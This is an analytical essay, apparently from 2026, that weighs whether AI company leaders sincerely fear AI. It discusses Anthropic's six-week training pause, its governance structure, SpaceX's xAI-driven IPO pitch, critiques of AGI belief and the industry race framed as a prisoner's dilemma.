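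Pausing before an accident is better evidence of belief than pausing after one. In July Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that cared only about its reputation might also pause after an accident, but it would have less reason to pause before one.

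*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's revenue triples every year, delaying its whole growth curve by six weeks would lower its revenue on any given date by about 12 per cent. Anthropic's real loss should be smaller, because it can keep selling and improving its existing models.

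The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The cost to the company is a better measure of its sincerity than those two to three days, which better reflect what the public gains.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this kind of rule in the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the whole industry to adopt delayed it by 126. During each wait, researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both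 delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

People who share Amodei's fears were divided. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. After Anthropic's earlier temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of separate decisions by each company.

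A sceptic could explain the delay by commercial motives alone. Anthropic had just gone public, businesses may prefer a supplier with a reputation for care, and better security protects the company's most valuable property. Amodei (2026) writes openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. If that strategy works, caution is profitable, which makes cautious decisions weaker evidence of a company's motives.

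### Votes and money

Anthropic described an unusual control structure when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else through a single special share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would not reduce those votes. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

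The pledges are good evidence that the founders want more than money, provided they keep them. Their voting power is more ambiguous evidence, since they could want to keep control because they fear what investors might demand or because they like power. Musk has even more control over SpaceX, the rocket company that bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Axios, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), puts his share of the votes at 85.1 per cent.

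The Trust is the more distinctive part of the arrangement because it stops the founders from choosing most of the board. Its authority has no end date, but the company can amend the rules behind it. OpenAI's board also had full legal authority in 2023, but it couldn't enforce its decision because the staff and the main investor would not accept it. Nobody will know how strong the Trust is until it opposes something that Anthropic's employees and investors badly want.

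### The pitch to investors

SpaceX used its vision of the future to sell shares. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that its mission was to make life multiplanetary, to understand the universe and "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars". It promised an "age of abundance" and said that settling other worlds would help protect humanity from existential risk.

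SpaceX also estimated that it could compete for a market worth $28.5 trillion a year. AI made up $26.5 trillion of this, or 93 per cent, while rockets and other space business made up $370 billion. The company's AI business took in $3.2 billion in 2025, less than one 8,000th of the estimated AI market, and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

The largest part of the estimate was $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI. That is about a fifth of the world economy, even though SpaceX left out China and Russia. Businesses would spend that much only if AI did a large share of the work people now do, so the figure depends on very capable AI, even though the product sounds ordinary.

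SpaceX's share sale raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). A shareholder group complained that SpaceX had not told investors that xAI's co-founders had left. Fortune (2026) noted the filing's "promotional quality" and suggested that SpaceX may have designed one of Musk's share awards partly to create excitement. Musk receives the award only if SpaceX leads the way in establishing a colony of at least a million people on Mars.

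This shows that a grand vision can help a company raise money, though Musk may still believe it. SpaceX also acted on the pitch, putting $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business took in during 2025. The two companies compete to build AI and describe its dangers differently, but both gain from the deal, and their business interests explain it better than any shared belief.

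The policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal thinks belief matters much more. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026), she argues that SpaceX's pitch depends on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is near, and that this claim comes from a cult-like set of beliefs that have spread far beyond the industry's fringes. She says believers expect to upload their minds and produce a successor to humanity, and think this justifies using whatever resources it takes. She thinks their ultimate aim is to make human labour unnecessary and replace democracy with the rule of a few rich men.

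Her best point is that politicians and journalists often treat the believers' conclusions as fact but find the beliefs behind them too strange to discuss. If a government accepts that people can only adapt to AI, the beliefs behind that conclusion affect policy even when no minister has heard of the singularity. Beliefs can also influence a company through its investors, because a chief executive who doesn't share them would still have to pursue AGI if shareholders had paid for it.

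Maréchal is less convincing when she describes what the industry as a whole wants. She defines the AI that believers expect as sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful, which goes far beyond OpenAI's definition. Most of the company heads have also dropped or changed Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn critics of AGI against treating its supporters as more alike than they are. Musk, Maréchal's main example, does talk about the light of consciousness and started a company to develop brain implants, but he is not typical.

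### A race that belief helped to start

The companies argue in their defence that somebody will build powerful AI, so careful people should be among the builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each group wanted to make the technology safer but also added another competitor. The competition between these companies therefore comes partly from their founders' fears about AI.

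Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. People in that situation can sincerely want to slow down and still keep racing, and it makes sense for them to ask for rules that bind everyone.

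But the example assumes that the winner gains something. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everybody, including its makers, has nothing to gain by building it first. The heads of the companies must think the danger is smaller than that, or that it is smaller if they are ahead. The second belief could be true, but it is convenient for them, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

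Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that Anthropic wants a slowdown. He told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The six-week delay is weak evidence against that. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Keeping that promise would be the clearest proof that the company can put its beliefs ahead of profit, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence it would take to convince Amodei that safe AI is impossible.
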